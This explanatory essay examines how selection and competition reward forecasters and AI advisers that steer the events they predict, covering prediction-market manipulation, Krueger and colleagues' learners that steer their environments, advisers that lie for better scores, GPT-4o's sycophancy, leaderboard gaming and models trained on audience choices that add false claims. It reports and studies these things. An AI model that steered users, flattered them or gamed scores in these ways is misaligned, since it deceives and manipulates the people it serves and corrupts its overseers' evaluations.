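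*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a contest over a single event in which one forecaster knows the true probability and the other knows nothing. If the event has a 70% chance of happening, the informed forecaster should claim certainty that it will happen. The ignorant one should also claim certainty, picking a side at random, and will win 40% of the time.

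Monroe and colleagues proved that a forecaster who is far ahead can improve their chance of winning by misreporting, however long the series of events. Suppose that one contestant can predict each of many events with 90% accuracy, while everyone else says 50% for everything. If the leader honestly reports 90%, more than 70% of the events must go the expected way for the leader to win. If the leader reports 70% instead, that threshold falls to 60%. The leader gives up some expected accuracy for a safer win. In a long contest, the gain is tiny, because the leader would almost certainly have won anyway. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

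Extreme forecasters also do well when people remember successes and forget false alarms. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters are careful and predict one market crash in ten, while the other 20 are reckless and predict a crash in 60% of years. When a crash comes, 8 careful forecasters and 12 reckless ones will have predicted it. An employer who hires a forecaster for having predicted the crash will probably get a reckless one.

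*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published by *The Wall Street Journal* were consistent with this. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make a correct extreme prediction. Customers could avoid mistaking such a success for good judgement by counting every forecast, but they seldom have the full record.

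### Betting on events that bettors can change

Prediction markets pay for accuracy directly. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Bad forecasters lose their own money, much as they do in Blume and Easley's models. But some traders can change the events they bet on.

Near the end of Coinbase's quarterly earnings call on 30 October 2025, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been watching a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3" so that those words would count. People had bet about $84,000 on the call through Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading prediction markets. Armstrong later said he had done it spontaneously, and there is no sign that he had placed a bet. But an executive who wanted to make money could have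 slipped the same words into an answer without anyone noticing.

The less likely an event seems, the more a trader can gain by causing it. At a price of 5 cents, $1,000 buys contracts that pay $20,000 if the event happens, compared with $2,000 at a price of 50 cents. A trader who secretly causes unlikely events will grow rich and look like a brilliant forecaster, so selecting forecasters by wealth rewards causing events as well as predicting them accurately.

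Influencing the outcome of one's own forecast isn't always harmful. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* mentions an investment firm that buys shares in troubled companies and replaces their managers, which makes its bet on a recovery come true. The same collection describes a suspicious 2017 poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. Whoever made up the poll may mainly have wanted to fool journalists, but anyone who knew it was fake could have profited from the fall. Kid Rock later said he would take a hard look at running, so the poll may have affected the race as well as the price.

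Some people have tampered with the evidence used to settle bets. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said someone had made an unauthorised change to its map of the fighting in Ukraine. The change appeared shortly before Polymarket used the map to settle bets on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter at *The Times of Israel*, said gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he rewrote a report about an Iranian missile strike on which their bets depended.

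American law bars exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. In February 2026 Kalshi disclosed that it had fined and suspended a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own race. The following month the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, urged particular care with contracts whose outcome one person or a small group could decide. Kalshi and Polymarket also tightened their rules against trading by people who can influence the result. Such rules are hard to enforce because an insider can ask a friend to place the bet. Limiting the size of bets on easily controlled events would reduce the temptation even when a friend places the bet, but it would also reduce the reward for honest research.

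### Do people act on the prices?

A price could also change the event even if no trader intends it to. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that people can use a prominent market price to judge what others expect, so donors, journalists and politicians can coordinate around it. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw reportedly rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day. Donors who saw that figure had another reason to hold back their money, which would have made withdrawal more likely.

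Nechepurenko expects a price change to influence people most when it lasts, when traders mostly agree on its direction, and when many of them contribute to it. He combines these features into an index and applies it to Polymarket's odds of a Trump victory. Trump's price jumped 11 cents after the debate, but only 2 cents of the rise remained four hours later, and the index was about 0.15. The price also rose 11 cents after the July assassination attempt on Trump, but it stayed up, and the index was about 0.68.

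These figures are rough because Nechepurenko had to estimate some of the inputs. He also did not test whether people responded more to the second price change than to the first. Even if they had, the assassination attempt could explain the difference, since it was likely to affect voters and donors whatever happened to the price. Manipulation could also look like consensus on the index, because a single group buying heavily in a thin market can produce one-sided trading. Nechepurenko notes that earlier research found mixed effects of public forecasts on behaviour, and he expects politicians and donors to respond much more than ordinary voters.

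He also cites evidence that the most prominent and heavily traded prediction market of the 2024 election was the least accurate of those compared. If people coordinate around prices, they may be following the market with the largest audience, even if other markets forecast better.

The clearest example of an election forecast affecting a powerful person's decision is the letter James Comey, then director of the FBI, sent to Congress shortly before the 2016 election. It said he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Comey later acknowledged that he had assumed she would win, as most forecasts implied, and that this had influenced his decision to send the letter. The example is not specific to prediction markets.

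## Can selection alone produce forecasters that steer events?

Traders who secretly cause the events they bet on do so deliberately, but a forecaster could also steer events without anyone intending it. If some forecasters happened to steer events, and this made them look more accurate, anyone who kept the most accurate forecasters would keep the ones that steered.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a machine that predicts the future. It raised the worry that such a machine would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because they come true.

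John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a learning algorithm wouldn't steer events by default, because it looks for patterns in data about itself just as it does in any other data. Maxwell contrasted it with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. The analyst realises that a column saying so would make investors sell, which would make it wrong, and so looks for a column that would still be right after everyone had read it. Software that only fits patterns won't do this extra search unless somebody adds it.

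Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments on Maxwell's essay that this depends on where the data come from. If the machine learns only from past events, its predictions can't have affected them, and Maxwell is right. But if its developers let it make forecasts, wait to see what happens, and train it on the results, training could favour versions whose forecasts come true because people heard them. The developers might not realise they had changed anything important, because both methods look like learning from data. Maxwell accepted that the second method was different and said he had been thinking of the first.

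### What ordinary training leaves out

Even a system that learns from the results of its own forecasts need not learn to steer. Most AI models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in whatever direction would have reduced its recent errors. As before, let R(p) be the chance of the event after someone publishes the forecast p. The average squared error is then

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

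The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. If R′(p) is the rate at which the true chance rises with the forecast, a small increase in the forecast changes the average error at the rate

2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p).

Gradient descent normally follows only the first term, because it treats the outcomes in its data as given. It stops adjusting the forecast at a fixed point, where p = R(p). In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that repeated gradient descent settles at a fixed point under suitable conditions. Which fixed point it reaches depends on arbitrary factors such as where it started.

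Selection among whole systems works differently because it compares their total errors, which include the effect of the forecast on the outcome. In the version of the loan example where refusal pushes the risk to 99%, suppose one model forecasts 5% for its thousand companies and another forecasts 99% for a different thousand. Both forecasts are right, so gradient descent changes neither model. But the average squared error is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.0099 for the second, so a developer who selected for accuracy would keep the second, whose forecasts ruined its companies.

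Ordinary training can still change the world by accident. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy described a machine that predicts either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to the probability it assigns each one. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine doesn't model the effect of its predictions, but B happens slightly more often than the machine predicts it, so training gradually makes it predict B more often. If it starts by predicting B half the time, and each new version learns only from the previous version's results, it predicts B about 82% of the time after 100 versions and almost always in the long run.

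Demski gave a more human example, in which someone asks the machine what they are going to do and then tends to do it. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still. This process reaches a fixed point without either of them trying to find one.

### The 0.5 test

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test that separates learning from steering. At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

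A learner that steers loses some accuracy on one number and gains more on the other. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. If it instead always predicts just over 0.5 for the number that controls the other, its error is about 1.25 on that number and zero on the other, or about 1.25 in total.

Gradient descent alone almost never led to steering. At any single step, predicting 0.5 instead of zero only adds to the error, so gradient descent pulls the prediction back down. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it compares their latest errors and replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn.

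With this addition, learners often predicted more than 0.5, although their goal was still to minimise the error on the current numbers. A learner whose prediction happens to be above 0.5 has an easier task at the next step, so it scores unusually well and the program copies it. Steering was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

In a second test, each learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowered the next round's payoff by a full point. A learner that always cooperated averaged zero, while one that always defected averaged minus half a point. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current round's payoff, which should have made them defect. Under ordinary training they did, but population-based training often produced cooperation. A learner that cooperated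 was giving up its assigned goal to improve its own future circumstances.

Cooperation also appeared when Krueger and colleagues replaced copying the best performers with a method that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over several rounds. Q-learning, a standard technique that estimates the value of each move, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without any population, though only from a specially chosen starting point. A learner that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, when payoffs are high anyway, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. Some kinds of training therefore reward steering, as selection does, and a developer may not know whether theirs is one of them.

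### Rotating the learners

To reduce steering, Krueger and colleagues ran many instances of the environment and moved every learner to a different one after each step. If a learner gives up accuracy to make the next step easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with copying after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

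The remedy failed in a simulation of a news website, where the learner had to predict which articles visitors would click. The simulation had ten types of visitor and ten types of article. Showing visitors an article made them more interested in that type, and visitors who liked what they saw came back more often. The learner could therefore become more accurate by learning what people liked, but also by changing their interests or driving away the visitors who were hardest to predict.

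When Krueger and colleagues selected the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps, accuracy improved sooner, but visitors' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of visitor within a few hundred steps, and its makeup changed faster with selection than without. At equal accuracy, selection was associated with extra change only when accuracy was above about 60%. Recommenders may have to be fairly accurate before selection can favour those that steer.

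Rotation made no clear difference to these results. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the website drifted apart, so what worked for one audience might not work for the next. Real audiences also differ, so the same problem could arise with them.

These are early results from very small models. Krueger and colleagues built an opportunity to steer into every test, and they call the news simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. The tests show that selection can produce steering when nobody has changed the goal, but they don't show how often this would happen where steering is difficult or its benefits take months to arrive.

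### Selection on language models

More recent work has applied selection to language models but has not yet tested steering. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI agents answer arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

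In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where agents paid for mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% where they paid for tokens. At first, agents in the token market wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost about 210 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents whose prompts led to shorter answers lasted longer, but a model that doesn't write out its working usually gets problems like these wrong.

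The agents didn't know the rules of their market, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they can't have planned any of this. In a comparison group, where the program removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise could be chance, or rewording the prompts may tend to improve them, in which case selection explains only part of the 94%. Selection clearly caused the fall to 10%.

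These agents had nothing to steer, because no answer can change the result of a sum. The experiment is still relevant because wrong answers spread even though nobody was paying for them. The market paid for short answers, which were usually wrong. Steering could spread the same way if it tended to accompany something customers pay for.

### When a fair score rewards steering

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, grades probabilities so that forecasters who can't affect the outcome get their best average score by reporting the true chance. Forecasters with influence can also improve their average score by making the event more certain, even if the forecast becomes somewhat less accurate. Selecting forecasters by such a score can therefore reward steering events as well as honesty.

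Suppose a company's true risk of default is 18% plus 0.4 times the published risk. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is 30%, which has an average squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 0% reassures lenders and lowers the true risk to 18%, which reduces the average squared error to 0.18. The forecaster therefore gets the best possible score by saying the company has no risk of default. This lie happens to help the company. But if the true risk were 42% plus 0.4 times the published risk, the honest forecast would be 70%, and the best-scoring forecast would be 100%. Publishing that forecast would raise the true risk to 82%.

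Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast isn't a fixed point, even though a fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. They also showed that some rules can keep a forecaster with limited influence as close to honesty as one likes on yes-or-no questions, but that no rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, these rules are impractical because they have to penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others.

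*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests grading only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, and leaving out the event's uncertainty. For squared error, estimating that gap requires two outcomes. Suppose two similar companies receive the same forecast p, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a company that defaults and 0 for one that survives. If the two outcomes are independent, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages out to the square of the gap. Every fixed point then gets the same perfect score, so the score would give a forecaster no reason to choose or avoid the forecast that ruins the company.

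Competition can also weaken the incentive to steer if every forecaster is small. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simple prediction market in which the outcome depends on the weighted average of everyone's forecasts. A forecaster with 1% of the weight bears the full cost of its own bad forecast but can hardly move the outcome. This is what happens to the company with an honest forecast of 30% if equally influential forecasters each try to get the best score:

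| Number of forecasters | Forecast each one publishes | True risk that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 29.9% |

The result can fail if one forecaster is much larger than the others. The small ones will still be accurate, but the large one can pull the average away from a fixed point. Also, only the forecasters who influence a particular event count toward the number of forecasters. Three agencies rate most large borrowers, so credit ratings would be in the middle of the table. Someone who consults one AI adviser in private is in the top row, however many other advisers are on the market.

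### Scoring forecasters against one another

A conditional forecast, like the teacher's "you will fail unless you study", can stay correct however people respond. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid forecast, "few infections with social distancing, many without", which can be right whatever the government does.

But the forecaster can still influence which response people choose. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains this with an example from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A client has two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%, and will take whichever the adviser says is more likely to succeed. The adviser is scored by another proper scoring rule, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

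An honest adviser sends the client to the 50% option and expects a score of

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.

Suppose the adviser instead claims that this option has only a 20% chance, while telling the truth about the other. The client takes the 25% option, and the adviser expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The adviser does better by lying, because an option that usually fails is easier to predict than one that succeeds about half the time. The lie is also very hard to catch. Nobody takes the better option, so nobody finds out how often it would have succeeded, and a quarter of the clients who take the worse one succeed, exactly as forecast.

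Hudson's solution is to use at least two advisers and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. If both advisers tell the same lie, each expects −0.56 minus −0.56, which is zero. Each also expects zero if both are honest, so they gain nothing by making the client's future more predictable.

The lie is also unstable. Suppose the client believes the more favourable forecast for each option, and one of the two advisers switches to the truth. The client now takes the 50% option. The honest adviser's expected score is −0.693 and the liar's is −0.916, so subtracting the rival's score leaves the honest adviser with 0.223 and the liar with −0.223. Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If one adviser oversells a bad option and the client takes it, a rival who forecast it honestly gets the better score.

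Hudson proved that in every equilibrium (where no adviser can do better by changing only its own forecasts), the client takes the best option and all the advisers are honest about it. They need not be completely honest about options the client doesn't take. In reply to a question online, Hudson added that the method also removes any incentive to make the world less predictable, because that would hurt all the advisers equally.

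In simulations with eight possible actions, AI models that Hudson trained without this correction became more accurate about the actions the client took and less accurate overall. The client's results stopped improving early. With the correction, both accuracy and the client's results kept rising. But Hudson deliberately trained the uncorrected models to take account of their effect on the client, so the simulations test the correction and don't show how often the problem would arise. The proof also assumes that all the advisers have the same information, which real advisers often don't.

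### How far does the comparison with markets go?

Like population-based training, a market selects whole systems by their results, and the successful ones spread. Markets don't normally apply Hudson's correction, which scores advisers relative to one another. Customers pay an adviser the same fee whether or not its rivals would have done better on the same question, and few put every question to several advisers and score the answers. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes and advisers alike, only this kind of relative scoring works, and concluded that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

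But customers don't choose purely on accuracy either, and this sometimes protects them. Under the Price equation, steering spreads only if advisers that steer gain customers faster than those that don't. In Hudson's example, the honest adviser's clients succeed half the time and the dishonest adviser's clients a quarter of the time. Customers who compared these results would leave the dishonest adviser, even though its forecasts scored better.

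Clients would have less protection against an adviser that steered them towards easy successes. Suppose a client can choose between a 95% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 60% chance of gaining $5,000. An adviser that exaggerates the risk of the second option, so that clients choose the first, will have a 95% success rate. It might well win the market, because it will have many satisfied customers who never learn what they gave up.

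Whether selection favors steering also depends on who benefits when an event becomes easier to predict. The learners that steered in Krueger and colleagues' tests kept the benefit because each stayed in its own environment. A rating agency that makes a default more certain also makes it easier to predict for every other agency that rates the same company, so it gains little advantage over them. An AI adviser that makes its own clients more predictable keeps more of the advantage, at least until those clients switch to another adviser.

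Selection in markets is also much slower than in these experiments. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 learners and sometimes copied the best ones after every step. If five developers each replaced their main model every three months, customers would have only 20 new models a year to choose from, and many would choose on price or convenience rather than accuracy. Competition between companies is therefore unlikely to produce subtle steering by itself.

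Selection can work faster on things smaller than companies. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents changed greatly within 25 rounds, although only their prompts differed. Users can also do the selecting. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users. Each chooses an AI model and a general attitude for it to take, and copies other users whose assistants do better in group games. A developer that tries many versions of an adviser on its customers and keeps the one that brings the most of them back is doing something close to population-based training.

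Developers can also train models directly on customers' reactions. If they reward a model when users rate it highly or return the next day, they reward whatever produced that reaction, including any change the model made in the user. Krueger and colleagues warn that whenever developers train on human feedback, a system can improve its performance by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A single training run could then produce behavior that might take years to emerge from competition between companies, if it emerged at all.

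A developer at least controls its own training, so it can change the target, rotate the learners or stop using the feedback. Nobody can do this for a market. But if steering keeps customers coming back, a developer that removes it may lose them to a competitor that keeps it.

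## What has commercial competition rewarded in AI advisers so far?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the new version within days because it was too sycophantic. Sycophancy is an AI adviser's tendency to support or flatter the user's existing view. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

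### How approval shaped GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added another signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

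A small change in how training signals are weighted can reverse which answers are rewarded. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the older signals and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20%, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are hypothetical, but OpenAI believes something similar happened, and that the update weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

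The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it measured whether users approved of the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model to win their approval.

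Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users went well, and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers.

Users reacted differently after the launch than in the trial. Many mocked the new model online, which suggests that flattery can please people in a few conversations but irritate them after a few days. But some users became very attached to other versions of GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it.

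### Do people want flattery?

Users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also gave good ratings to conversations that could have harmed them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude agreed that other people were persecuting the user, and in others it wrote entire romantic messages for the user to send. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

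Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given during the conversation can't record that later regret. However, few people rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. They may also have liked something else about these conversations, such as getting help at a difficult time.

Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People rated the agreeable model higher than the disapproving one, by about 9% for quality and 13% for how likely they were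 to use it again. They also trusted it more, and after talking to it they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no such demand for more flattery. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, or what a taxpayer owed. They said which way they were leaning, then discussed about two-thirds of the decisions with a chatbot. It was either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

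People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this last result was only weakly significant. The choice of model had a much larger effect, with people more than five percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again when it used GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

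Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leaning than people who had no chatbot, and did better on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their initial leaning. The useful information in the other 38% of its points seems to have outweighed the flattery. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the points were supportive, and the average effect on people's choices disappeared.

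Both studies could be right, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval. They had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may like agreement up to a point and find any more of it useless or annoying.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone describing a quarrel usually wants to have been in the right, and no later event will settle whether they were. Someone estimating the tax on a bonus wants the correct figure. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to ask for AI help when a question had a right answer, and less likely when it was a moral one. Flattery could therefore lose an assistant customers on questions like taxes while gaining it customers on questions about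 their marriages.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but there was no significant upward trend after 2024. They take this as a sign that competition isn't making models more sycophantic, but also suggest that companies may already supply about as much agreement as users want. If so, the market could have rewarded flattery in the past and then stopped, which would also produce a flat trend. The comparison used only each model's first reply, so it would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

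Neither experiment measured whether real customers stayed or left. Cheng and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose a chatbot for one more task, with a small chance that the choice would count.

### Winning votes on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards come closer to a contest between companies. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Developers advertise high rankings, so votes can bring in customers.

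Arena voters partly reward presentation. In August 2024 the Arena's researchers adjusted the rankings for the length and formatting of answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and GPT-4o mini fell from a rank that had been surprisingly high for a small, cheap model.

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on the Arena. The public version later ranked 32nd. Shivalika Singh and co-authors then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before the launch. Testing many versions and publishing the best score resembles a borrower shopping for credit ratings. If 27 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the criticism, but they tightened their rules after Meta's entry.

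Developers will evidently tailor a model to voters if a ranking depends on it. Voters don't necessarily prefer wrong answers, since the models at the top of the Arena have mostly also done well on tests that have correct answers. But a visitor who votes within a minute of asking a question has seldom checked the facts and can't yet know whether the advice will work.

### Training models to win customers

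El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models directly on an audience's choices. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

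Another AI model checked the messages for false claims. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
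| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts won more readers while containing less disinformation, and the same happened with the first training method. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

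The link between competitive success and deception is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. Qwen's false claims about products rose by about 40% while its sales hardly changed, so customers don't seem to have rewarded the falsehoods. Training on persuasive writing may have made the model exaggerate whether or not that helped it sell.

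Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, in 56% of 925 comparisons. The gain in persuasiveness therefore wasn't limited to simulated customers, but this result doesn't show that the false claims produced it. The simulated customers never received the products, so they couldn't return them or warn others. In a real market, some of the deception would cost the seller money.

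The study is about training on market feedback. No company in it gained or lost customers, so it doesn't test market selection. It's closer to what OpenAI did when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training.

### When rivals' biases cancel out

Competition might also make AI advisers serve their users well even if every company would rather serve itself. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proved that this can happen when the companies are biased in different enough ways. Its example is a doctor who consults AI advisers that belong to drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

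Suppose a patient would gain 6 from drug A and 8 from drug B, and each company counts an extra 4 if the doctor prescribes its drug. The last row adds physiotherapy, which neither company sells.

| Treatment | Benefit to patient | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Physiotherapy | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

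If the doctor is choosing only between the drugs, the average of the companies' values is the patient's benefit plus 2. The biases cancel out, although neither company is unbiased. Formally, the condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' interests, plus a constant, comes close to the user's:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c ≈ u.

Here each U is what one provider gains from the user's choice, u is what the user gains, c is the constant, and no weight w can be negative.

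When this condition holds, a situation where every provider gives bad advice is unstable. If the doctor prescribes drug A because neither adviser has explained that B is better, company B gets 6 instead of 12, so it will explain this. Company A would do the same for a patient who needed drug A. More generally, whenever the user does worse than they could, the mix of the providers' gains is also lower than it could be, so at least one provider would gain by giving better advice.

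Collina and colleagues proved one version of this for users who consult every adviser and another for users who try them all and keep the best one. The second version needs fewer assumptions about what the advisers know, and it seems closer to how people choose an assistant. In simulations of this version, users did at least as well as the theory predicted.

Physiotherapy breaks the condition because it's the best treatment for the patient, but the average of the companies' values favours drug B. More competition would help here. With ten companies, each gaining only from its own drug, the average bonus for any drug would fall from 2 to 0.4, so physiotherapy would rank first. But if every company gained 4 whenever the doctor prescribed any drug, the average would favour drugs by 4 however many companies there were, because a bias that all providers share can't cancel out.

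How far the biases of real AI companies differ is an open question. Collina and colleagues found that a mix of language models' answers to opinion polls matched individual people's answers better than any single model did. That is encouraging for questions on which models' opinions differ. But all 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison leaned towards the user's side, so mixing them would still produce sycophancy.

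The theory also assumes that users can tell which adviser serves them best. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who discussed their quarrels gave higher ratings to the adviser that made them less willing to apologise. If they were wrong about what was good for them, companies competing for their business would have an incentive to give them the wrong advice.

A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), studies markets with many different users. If providers can offer each user a personalised model, then under a fairly weak version of the condition, every user does about as well as they would with an adviser devoted to their interests that knew only what all the providers know. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, competition can fail completely, with no model giving anyone useful information.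 A provider might withhold a fact from everyone because some users would act on it in ways that hurt the provider. With personalised models, it has to compete for each user separately.

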